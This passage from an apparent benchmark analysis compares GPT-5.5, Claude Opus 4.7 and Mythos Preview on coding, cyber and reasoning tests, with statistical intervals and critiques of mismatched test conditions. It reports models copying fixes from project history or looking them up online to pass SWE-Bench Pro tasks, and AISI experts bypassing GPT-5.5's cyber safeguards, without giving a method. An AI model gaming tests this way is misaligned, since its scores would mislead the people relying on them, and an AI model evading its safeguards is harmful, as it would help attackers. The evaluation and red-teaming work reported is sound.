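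Anthropic could clear this up fairly easily by saying whether the history was available in its own tests or by rerunning the benchmark without it.

### DeepSWE, a test with new tasks

Datacurve published its audit together with a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch instead of reusing past changes, and it never submitted the solutions to the public projects, as Epoch AI explains. A model therefore has no public answer to memorize or look up. The agents have no internet access, and the hand-written tests check what the program does, not how the model wrote it.

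The ranking is the reverse of the one on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 56% and Opus 4.7 solved 54%. GPT-5.5's 16-point lead over Opus 4.7 amounts to about 18 tasks. The simple formula gives the lead a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95% interval of 3.5 to 28.5 points. Datacurve ran every model on the full set four times, which reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

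DeepSWE may show how the models actually rank without memorized or copied answers. Its tests also seem more reliable. In Datacurve's audit, they rejected 1.1% of working solutions and accepted 0.3% of faulty ones.

But DeepSWE also tests larger tasks with shorter instructions. Its reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, and its task descriptions are less than half as long. Datacurve found that Claude models often overlooked part of a request with several parallel requirements. In one task, Opus 4.7 added a feature to one version of a program's engine but not to the version that handles several operations at once. This weakness would matter more on DeepSWE's larger tasks even if memorized answers and faulty tasks had not affected any SWE-Bench Pro scores.

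The instructions also differ. SWE-Bench Pro forbids models from modifying the tests, which seems to lead them not to write their own. Opus 4.7 wrote and ran new tests in 28% of its SWE-Bench Pro runs and in more than 80% of its DeepSWE runs. The two benchmarks therefore can't rule out that Opus 4.7 is better at short repairs and GPT-5.5 at longer projects.

Datacurve is a startup with a commercial interest in these results, because flaws in SWE-Bench Pro strengthen the case for its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It has published the tasks, the harness and the full records of the runs, so others can check its work. It also acknowledges that its harness makes every model edit files through the command line, without the editing tools that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models to use. This could lower both models' scores, possibly by different amounts.

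*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes a June revision in which Datacurve removed unreliable tests and began grading each solution in a clean environment, separate from the one in which the agent had worked. The scores and the models' rankings stayed close to the original results, so GPT-5.5's lead doesn't seem to depend on the faults that Datacurve fixed.

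## CyberGym and other tests of hacking skill

On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known security flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. The test has enough tasks that chance can't explain the difference. But Anthropic had experimented with weakening Opus 4.7's hacking skills, and new harness settings alone raised the older Opus 4.6's score by almost as much as GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview scored about 83%, nearly the same as GPT-5.5, which is surprising because Anthropic had restricted Mythos largely because of its hacking skills.

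### Reproducing a known flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 security flaws from 188 open-source projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software with random inputs. For each task, the model gets the code from before the fix, a runnable copy of the program and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test and revise its attempts.

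A script then runs the input on the versions of the program from just before and just after the fix. Both versions contain added checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. An input passes if it crashes the old version and leaves the fixed one running. If both crash, the model has probably hit some other flaw, and the attempt fails. Any input that works gets credit, so CyberGym avoids the problem in SWE-Bench Pro, where tests can require one programmer's particular solution.

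The tasks are hard for people too. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. GPT-5 had the best result in their paper, 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks.

The CyberGym paper also checked for contamination by comparing four models' results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. It found no significant difference. This check probably wouldn't work for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, because the newest vulnerability in the benchmark became public in April 2025, a year before their release.

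### Which gaps exceed chance

OpenAI also lists GPT-5.4 at 79.0%. Anthropic reports a score of 0.83 for Mythos Preview, from one attempt at each task, and the Substack analysis *How good is Mythos?* reports 83.1%. The intervals below use the simple formula and treat the models' results as independent.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap in tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 20 | −1.4 to 4.0 |
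| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 | 2.8 | 42 | 0.0 to 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.7 | 8.7 | 131 | 5.7 to 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview over Opus 4.7 | 10.0 | 151 | 7.1 to 12.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both clearly beat Opus 4.7, but Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be luck. GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 is borderline. If the results of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for that gain would be 0.8 to 4.8 points, while the interval for Mythos Preview's lead would still include zero.

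More than a third of the tasks come from ten projects, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat larger. Even if they were twice as large, GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 would still be statistically significant.

### Why the lead over Opus 4.7 is hard to interpret

Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training. It didn't describe how or say how well this worked, but the scores suggest that the attempt may have had some effect. Opus 4.7 beats Opus 4.6 by 10.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro but scores slightly lower on CyberGym, with 73.1% to Opus 4.6's 73.8%.

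That isn't proof, because models that are better at coding don't always do better on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues tested three models specially trained for SWE-bench, and none solved more than 2% of the CyberGym tasks. Still, any deliberate reduction would make the 8.7 points a poor measure of general ability, although a customer who wants a model for security work may not care about the reason.

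Scores also depend on the harness. Anthropic originally reported 66.6% for Opus 4.6 and raised this to 73.8% after changing its harness settings to draw out more of the model's cyber skill. The same model solved about 109 more tasks. The 7.2-point increase is more than four-fifths of GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.4's score varies even more. It was 66.3% in comparisons from the time of the Opus 4.7 launch, almost 13 points below the figure in OpenAI's table a week later. The gap could come from different harness settings or from safeguards that blocked some attempts. The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scores probably come from different testers, so a similar mismatch could inflate or shrink GPT-5.5's 8.7-point lead.

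GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which nearly tied, were also tested under unequal conditions. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview's cyber tests at default effort with its usual thinking mode off, although the model had a tool for thinking between steps. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort. In the 2025 paper, more reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0% but helped the Claude models only modestly, so it's hard to guess how much Mythos Preview would have gained from it.

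### Were the safeguards on?

Safeguards that refuse or block dangerous requests could make a capable model fail. OpenAI doesn't say whether any were active in its CyberGym run, only that it used a research environment. A later result suggests that refusals lowered GPT-5.5's score very little. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted security specialists, scored 81.9% in OpenAI's May chart. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive. If GPT-5.5 had refused many CyberGym tasks, the permissive version should have scored clearly higher.

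Ordinary users may not get the same performance. In an example from that announcement, GPT-5.5 by default declines to write a demonstration of a published vulnerability, but writes one for a user OpenAI has verified as a defender.

Anthropic used automated monitoring to detect misuse of Mythos Preview but didn't block anything, because only vetted partners had access. This monitoring is unlikely to have lowered the model's score.

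Opus 4.7 is the least certain case because Anthropic released it with safeguards that block high-risk requests, and the launch announcement doesn't say whether they were on during the CyberGym run. They were probably off, since Anthropic was trying to measure as much of the model's skill as possible. In its May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic also compared that model with its predecessor without safeguards. If the safeguards were on in April, the 73.1% score understates what Opus 4.7 can do.

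### The near-tie in outside tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on two kinds of exercise. The first is a set of shorter tasks in which a model must break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The second kind uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

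AISI's first results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were close. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, averaged over five runs, and completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on expert-level tasks, plus or minus 15.9 points, and completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to early AISI results in OpenAI's system card.

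*How good is Mythos?* used public test scores, including AISI's, to assess whether Mythos Preview was an unusual jump. It found the model "essentially tied" with GPT-5.5 on every comparable cyber test. It roughly estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the trend set by earlier models, and that GPT-5.5 was a little over a month ahead. It noted that GPT-5.5 might be ahead on a fixed budget because it is cheaper.

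AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the new results.

| AISI cyber range | Earlier Mythos Preview | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 at first, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | not completed | 3 of 10 | not completed |

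Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better at The Last Ones. If two models were equally likely to complete it, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview did better on both ranges, and no other model had completed Cooling Tower.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to the two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier one, an internal checkpoint, was very close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received the stronger one in April. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put the April version about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

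Those intervals overlap, and Mythos Preview doesn't have a large lead on every test. On CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long hacking exercises by the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 26%. Irregular told Epoch AI that results from the different developers were comparable.

The two versions don't explain the near-tie on CyberGym, because Anthropic says the results in its card come from the final model unless it notes otherwise. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym has become too easy to separate the best models. It found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague and the instructions aren't very clear that the model must use the flaw described. According to Anthropic, leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Many of the remaining failures could therefore be crashes caused by the wrong flaw.

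*How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym as far from saturated and calls it the best evidence against a large jump in cyber skill. Epoch AI's explanation is more convincing because it gives a specific reason why scores might stop rising in the low 80s, though Epoch AI hasn't shown how many failures have that cause. If Epoch AI is right, the near-tie is weak evidence of which model is better at hacking.

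### What CyberGym leaves out

In CyberGym's main test, the model is told which flaw to look for and only has to cause a crash. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model can find unknown flaws or develop exploits, which use a flaw to gain access or control. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of those two abilities.

Finding a flaw without a description is much harder. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the code, it succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with about 9% when it also had the descriptions.

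To test exploit development, Anthropic used flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had since fixed. Each model had five attempts at each of 50 groups of known crashes, 250 in all, to turn a crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview did this reliably and used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not consistently. The test left out some of Firefox's normal defenses, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a complete, up-to-date browser. GPT-5.5 was not tested.

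Epoch AI likewise finds the clearest advance in exploit development, where it considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5. It is less sure about the advance in finding vulnerabilities. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organizations was 262% above its 2025 baseline, but the increase could be partly due to the money Anthropic and others were spending to find them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, reported that Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

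CyberGym also covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and doesn't include attacks on networks. AISI's ranges do, but they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Newer tests cover some of what CyberGym misses. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, which tests whether models can discover and repair flaws as well as reproduce them. By July, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from the cyber evaluations it listed for Claude Opus 5 and was using others, including two exploit-development benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

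### Two release decisions

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, but not Critical, in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess dangerous capabilities. A Critical model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search widely used, well-protected software for flaws, in campaigns that could last several days. The model found promising memory errors but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI says the model's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work. Irregular tested the model separately and found it could give a novice or moderately skilled attacker significant help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls the High rating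 "a conservative deployment posture".

OpenAI argues that these skills will spread anyway, so defenders should get them early. It gave GPT-5.5 automated filters for risky requests and reserved the more permissive settings for verified users. Anthropic also wanted to help defenders, but it gave them the stronger model before anyone else. Anthropic's risk policy didn't require this, so the decision can't be translated into a High or Critical rating.

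If the two models really are equal, Anthropic's restriction looks less useful, because attackers could use GPT-5.5 instead, but a tie could just as well mean that OpenAI released its model too freely. Skeptics also point out that GPT-5.5's release didn't cause a cyber catastrophe. That doesn't show that unrestricted access would be safe, because the public version has safeguards that may have prevented some misuse.

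AISI's experts spent six hours developing a method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then made changes, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

The companies' exploit tests are more relevant to these decisions than the 1.3-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on CyberGym. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, while OpenAI could not get a complete exploit from GPT-5.5 in its own tests. The targets and methods differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give Anthropic a reason for greater caution.

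## A trade magazine's comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Buntz compared it with Mythos Preview by putting the two companies' published scores in one table. Nine rows had scores from both companies. Buntz concluded that Mythos Preview led on six, GPT-5.5 Pro led on one and two were ties. The scores don't fully support this conclusion, because two of the six leads are well within chance error and a third, on GraphWalks, is much smaller than it looks in the table.

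| Row | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Verdict in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 58.6% | – | 64.3% | Mythos leads |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82% (92.1% in a re-run) | 82.7% | – | 69.4% | Tie |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.5% | 93.6% | – | 94.2% | Tie |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 46.9% | Mythos leads |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 52.2% | 57.2% | 54.7% | Mythos leads |
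| BrowseComp | 86.9% | 84.4% | 90.1% | 79.3% | GPT-5.5 Pro leads |
| CyberGym | 83% | 81.8% | – | 73.1% | Mythos leads |
| OSWorld-Verified | 79.6% | 78.7% | – | 78.0% | Mythos leads |
| GraphWalks, search task | 80.0% | 45.4% | – | 41.2% (Opus 4.6) | Mythos leads |

Buntz ran no tests. The Mythos Preview scores come from Anthropic's system card and all the others from OpenAI. Buntz acknowledges many of the problems with comparing these scores, and lists different harnesses, different tools and possible contamination in the notes. But the summary at the top still says Mythos Preview "appears to lead cleanly" on six rows, one of which the article calls a soft comparison.

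### Small gaps with different labels

The next table shows Mythos Preview's lead over the standard GPT-5.5. The intervals use the simple formula and treat the models' results as independent. GraphWalks is missing because its score isn't a share of tasks passed.

| Row | Lead in points | Lead in tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 19.2 | 140 | 14.5 to 23.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 15.4 | 385 | 12.7 to 18.1 |
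| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 12.5 | 313 | 9.8 to 15.2 |
| BrowseComp | 2.5 | 32 | −0.2 to 5.2 |
| CyberGym | 1.2 | 18 | −1.5 to 3.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.9 | 2 | −3.8 to 5.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 0.9 | 3 | −5.0 to 6.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | −0.7 | −1 | −11.9 to 10.5 |

Buntz treated a 0.9-point gap as a tie on GPQA Diamond but as a Mythos lead on OSWorld-Verified. He called the GPQA result a tie because the benchmark is saturated, with the best models all scoring in the mid-90s and little room left to tell them apart. Later results support this. In June, Anthropic reported 94.1% for Claude Mythos 5, slightly below Mythos Preview even though Mythos 5 is its stronger successor, and said it planned to stop reporting the benchmark. But saturation on GPQA doesn't make the OSWorld-Verified gap any more meaningful. That gap is about three tasks, which is within chance error. The 1.2-point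 gap on CyberGym is too, so a consistent rule would call both results ties.

Mythos Preview may be ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 despite the tie, because the two scores probably come from different harnesses. GPT-5.5 scored only 73.2% when Vals AI tested it in Terminus-2, the harness Anthropic used for Mythos Preview. With 89 tasks, though, even a 9-point gap could be luck. Buntz rightly didn't use the 92.1% from Anthropic's re-run, since nobody had run GPT-5.5 under those conditions.

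### A tool bug on OSWorld-Verified

On OSWorld-Verified, a model operates a live Ubuntu computer with a mouse and keyboard, and Anthropic allowed up to 100 actions per task. In its May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic said it had been underreporting its models' scores. Its zoom tool had a bug that appeared when a model sent several actions at once. Anthropic fixed the bug, raised the output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn and reran the older models. Opus 4.7's score rose from 78.0% to 82.8%, and in the June card, Mythos Preview's rose from 79.6% to 85.4%.

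R&D World (2026) used the new score in a June update of its comparison, where Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 6.7 points. By the simple formula, that lead has an interval of 1.1 to 12.3 points. Buntz's verdict on this row may therefore have been right, although the April scores weren't enough to establish that.

The new lead is also less certain than it looks, because Anthropic improved its setup and retested its own models, while GPT-5.5's score is still from April. OpenAI's setup may not have had the same kind of bug, but it may have had others that nobody has found. The revision also puts Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 4.1 points, reversing their order in OpenAI's launch table.

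### What the memorization screen compared

Mythos Preview's largest lead outside GraphWalks is on SWE-Bench Pro, where it solved about 140 more of the 731 tasks than GPT-5.5. In the note on this row, Buntz writes that Anthropic's analysis shows "Mythos's margin holds on decontaminated subsets". The table also lists GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so readers will naturally take this to mean the margin over those two models.

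Anthropic's screen compared Mythos Preview with two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic published the results before either GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 was out. The screen therefore supports Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude models but provides no direct evidence about its lead over GPT-5.5.

The lead is probably real anyway, because it is so large. Suppose the screen removed 15% of SWE-Bench Pro, the top of Anthropic's range for the three SWE-bench tests, and that Mythos Preview had solved every one of those tasks and GPT-5.5 none. On the remaining tasks, Mythos Preview would still lead by

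(19.2 − 15) / (1 − 0.15) = 4.9 points.

If the screen removed 8%, the bottom of the range, the lead would be at least 12.2 points. A screen that included GPT-5.5's patches might flag other tasks, and no screen catches every memorized task. But memorization would have to be much more common than Anthropic found to explain the whole gap.

Faulty tasks are also unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI later estimated that about 219 of the tasks were broken. If the two models did equally well on the other tasks, Mythos Preview must have solved 140 more of the broken ones than GPT-5.5, a difference of 64 percentage points.

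Copying from the project's history is harder to rule out. If Mythos Preview copied 18% of its passing solutions, the share Datacurve found for Opus 4.7 in a small sample, and couldn't have solved any of those tasks by itself, its score would fall to 63.8%, still 5 points above GPT-5.5's. Several of these problems together could erase the lead only if each were close to its worst case.

### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

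Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Buntz calls the 15.4-point gap without tools the "largest clean Mythos lead", and that seems fair. A model answering without tools needs little harness, so fewer test conditions can differ. However, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview at max effort and had Opus 4.6 grade the answers, while OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort and doesn't name its grader. These differences could plausibly move the score by a few points, but are very unlikely to move it by 15.

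The tester has more choices to make in the version with tools. Anthropic let Mythos Preview search the web, open pages, run code and call its tools from that code. The harness condensed the model's history every 50,000 tokens, which let the model use up to 3 million tokens in total.

With web access, the model might also find the answers online. Anthropic blocked web addresses known to host or discuss the exam, including all of Hugging Face, several homework-help sites, and individual papers and blog posts. Opus 4.6 then checked every transcript and flagged any attempt in which the model seemed to have retrieved an answer from such a source. Anthropic counted the confirmed cases as wrong.

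OpenAI labels its row only "with tools" and doesn't list the tools, the token budget or any blocked sites. A looser blocklist would have helped GPT-5.5 and a smaller budget would have hurt it, so the comparison could be biased in either direction.

Anthropic's tools don't seem to have created Mythos Preview's lead, however, because it is larger without them. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 10.8 points and Mythos Preview's by 7.9. The lead depends more on which OpenAI model is compared. With tools, it is 12.5 points over GPT-5.5, 7.5 over GPT-5.5 Pro and 6.0 over the older GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 58.7% and isn't in Buntz's table. Without tools, no OpenAI model in the launch tables comes within 13 points of Mythos Preview.

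### GraphWalks: one score for two lengths

GraphWalks gives the model a long text describing a network of points with random-looking names. In the search task, the model must list the points a certain number of steps from a starting point. In Buntz's table, Mythos Preview scores 80.0% and GPT-5.5 scores 45.4%. The gap of 34.6 percentage points is the widest in the article.

The table compares Mythos Preview's average over shorter and longer problems with GPT-5.5's score on only the longer, harder ones. Anthropic pooled problems of 256,000 and 1 million tokens into one score, and notes that half of them exceed the 1-million-token limit of its public API. OpenAI reported the two lengths separately, and GPT-5.5 scored 73.7% on the shorter problems and 45.4% on the longer ones. Buntz explains the different lengths in a note, but the row still counts toward the six leads.

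Anthropic separated the two lengths in June, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Text length | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 tokens | 85.7% | 73.7% | 12.0 |
| 1 million tokens | 74.3% | 45.4% | 28.9 |
| Average of the two | 80.0% | 59.6% | 20.4 |

Mythos Preview leads at both lengths, so the verdict still holds, but the average lead is about 14 points smaller than the one in the article.

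Anthropic's changes to the scoring and the prompt may account for some of the remaining gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI used the original rules, 10% of the questions had no correct points, and GPT-5.5 left all of those questions blank. Anthropic's rule gives full marks for such blanks, so it would add 10 percentage points to GPT-5.5's score. That would close most of the gap at 256,000 tokens but only about a third of it at 1 million.

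GPT-5.4's scores are another reason for caution. Anthropic's April card lists that model at 21.4% for the pooled range, but OpenAI's later scores of 62.5% and 9.4% average about 36%. Either the two companies' pools contain different mixes of problems or something else about the test changed.

Buntz also left out a row that would have favored Mythos Preview. GraphWalks has a second task, finding the points that link to a given point, and both companies' April documents include scores for it. In the June figures, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 on that task by 9.8 points at the shorter length and by 37.0 at the longer.

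### BrowseComp and the choice of GPT-5.5 Pro

Buntz gives OpenAI the lead on only one benchmark, BrowseComp, where GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1% and Mythos Preview scored 86.9%. The standard GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%, 2.5 points below Mythos Preview. If the article had used that score instead of Pro's, Mythos Preview would lead on seven benchmarks and tie on two by the article's labels, and OpenAI would lead on none.

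The case for using Pro is that it is OpenAI's strongest version and its price per input token is much closer to Mythos Preview's than GPT-5.5's is. But Pro also uses extra parallel computation on each answer, while Mythos Preview's 86.9% comes from a single agent. Claude models can gain from parallel work too. In Anthropic's May tests, a group of cooperating agents raised Opus 4.8's BrowseComp score from 84.3% to 88.5%. The larger problem is that Pro has scores in only three of the nine rows. A table that includes Pro where available compares Mythos Preview with the better of two models in those rows and with GPT-5.5 alone in the rest.

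Contamination makes a 2.5-point lead even less certain. Anthropic says that some BrowseComp answers have leaked online and probably ended up in its training data. To estimate the effect, it ran Mythos Preview without tools or thinking, and the model got 24.0% right. Some of those answers came at the end of long transcripts in which the model was clearly working through the possibilities, so Anthropic also looked at only the answers from transcripts of up to 5,000 tokens. Of these, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorization.

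It would be wrong to subtract 15.1 points from 86.9, because the model could have found many of those answers by searching. A more useful calculation removes the suspect questions altogether. If Mythos Preview had memorized a share *m* of all the answers and got every one of them right in the main test, its score on the other questions would be

(0.869 − m) / (1 − m).

With m = 0.151, this gives 84.6%, which is 2.3 points below the published score and almost level with GPT-5.5's 84.4%. With m = 0.24, it gives 82.8%. But GPT-5.5 may have memorized answers too, and OpenAI published no estimate of how much. Contamination could explain nearly all of Mythos Preview's lead on this row or none of it.

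Anthropic's June card raises Mythos Preview's score to 87.9%. That would still put it between the two OpenAI models, 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and 2.2 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

### How much a joined table can settle

Comparing scores from two developers' tables is most reliable when the gap is larger than differences in test conditions could plausibly produce. Anthropic's changes on OSWorld-Verified raised Mythos Preview's score by 5.8 points. New harness settings had already added 7.2 points to Opus 4.6's score on CyberGym, and the Terminal-Bench re-run added 10 to Mythos Preview's. On tests where models act over many steps, a gap of less than about 7 points between two companies' scores is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even when the benchmark is large enough to rule out chance.

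The leads on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, and GraphWalks at 1 million tokens are well above that. Opus 4.7's scores add some support. It scores lower than Mythos Preview in all eight rows where Buntz had an Opus 4.7 figure, yet it beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro and both versions of Humanity's Last Exam, so it would be surprising if Mythos Preview didn't beat GPT-5.5 on those tests too.

When two models' scores are close, they can be compared only if both models are run under the same rules. Outside testers did this for some hacking skills. On ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits of the intended kind and GPT-5.5 produced 120, according to a later R&D World article.

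A table that combines the two companies' results can also include only the tests that both chose to report. Anthropic's summary table has no row for GDPval, so the article can't compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on the professional work that OpenAI put near the top of its announcement. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's card also has no scores for FinanceAgent, OfficeQA Pro, MCP Atlas, FrontierMath, MRCR or ARC-AGI.

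Eight of the 12 rows on which GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in OpenAI's tables have no Mythos Preview score, compared with two of the eight rows on which it lost. The tests with scores for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview therefore lean toward those on which Claude models do well, although Buntz was only using the scores available.

The results in Anthropic's card alone are even more favorable to Mythos Preview. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* charted them against the best competitor Anthropic listed for each test. Where Mythos Preview was ahead, its median lead was 13.1 points. Its lead on CyberGym was 16 points, which shrank to 1.2 points when GPT-5.5 was included.

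Mythos Preview might well have led on some of the missing tests too. It scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, so there is no reason to think it is weak at mathematics. But GPT-5.5's largest leads over Opus 4.7 were on MRCR, and it led by 12.5 points on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The April documents don't show whether Mythos Preview would have matched GPT-5.5 on either test.

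## Independent tests and later re-runs

Several outside groups have run GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 under the same rules. GPT-5.5 leads on two indexes that combine many benchmarks and appears to lead on recent coding tasks, but its margins are mostly small. When people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, they tend to prefer Claude. Few outsiders could test Mythos Preview, so comparisons with the other two models rely mainly on estimates.

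### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs ten benchmarks itself and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. In the version it used in April, the ten tests fell into four equally weighted groups:

- **Agents:** GDPval-AA and the customer-service test τ²-Bench Telecom
- **Coding:** Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode
- **General ability:** tests of long documents, following instructions and factual knowledge
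- **Science:** Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and the physics test CritPt

GPT-5.5 scored 60 at xhigh effort and Opus 4.7 scored 57 at max, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These scores are rounded. Doroshenko, who publishes a newsletter on benchmark results, lists Opus 4.7 at 57.28, so the gap before rounding is between 2.2 and 3.2 points. Artificial Analysis gave no margin of error in its announcement. A 3-point lead in the index could come from a single area, since a 12-point lead in one of the four groups and ties in the others would produce it.

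OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis access to GPT-5.5 before release but didn't choose the tests in the firm's index. The index includes GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, where Opus 4.7 was ahead in OpenAI's own tables. It is therefore better evidence of GPT-5.5's general strength than a count of the model's wins on the benchmarks OpenAI selected.

The costs differ more than the scores. The table gives the approximate cost of running the whole index once. The figure for GPT-5.5 at xhigh is calculated from Artificial Analysis' statement that the model was 30% cheaper to run at that setting than Opus 4.7 at max.

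| Model and effort | Index score | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 60 | $3,400 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 57 | $1,200 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 57 | $4,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | $900 |

GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 4.7 at max effort for a quarter of the cost. The two models' prices per token are similar, so most of the saving must come from GPT-5.5 using fewer tokens. Comparing against max effort makes Opus 4.7 look especially expensive, but GPT-5.5 at low effort also roughly matched Opus 4.7 with reasoning turned off, for about $500 rather than $1,000. Gemini reached a score of 57 at the lowest cost.

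### Knowing more and guessing more

The two models behave very differently when they don't know an answer, which the index doesn't show. AA-Omniscience, the index's test of factual knowledge, has 6,000 expert-level questions, and a model can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.7.

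GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all questions. Out of every 100 questions, it got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and it declined or partly answered the other six. The benchmark's overall score appears to be right answers minus wrong ones, which gives GPT-5.5 its published score of 20. Opus 4.7 scored 26, which, combined with its hallucination rate, implies that it got about 46 right and 20 wrong, and declined or partly answered about 34.

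Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the net value is 57 − 37*k* for GPT-5.5 and 46 − 20*k* for Opus 4.7, so GPT-5.5 is ahead only when *k* is below about 0.65. Someone who can check every answer might prefer GPT-5.5, but Opus 4.7 is probably the better choice for someone who has to rely on the answers.

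### SWE-Bench Pro in a common harness

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tests models on SWE-Bench Pro without the developers' own harnesses. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every model uses the Terminus-2 harness on all 731 public tasks, with 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and up to 100 minutes per task.

CAIS also found that agents could look up the fixes in the project's stored history or on GitHub. It therefore replaced the real history with a new one containing a single entry, and blocked the main GitHub addresses. It restored the original history only for grading. CAIS warns that a stronger model might still get around these measures.

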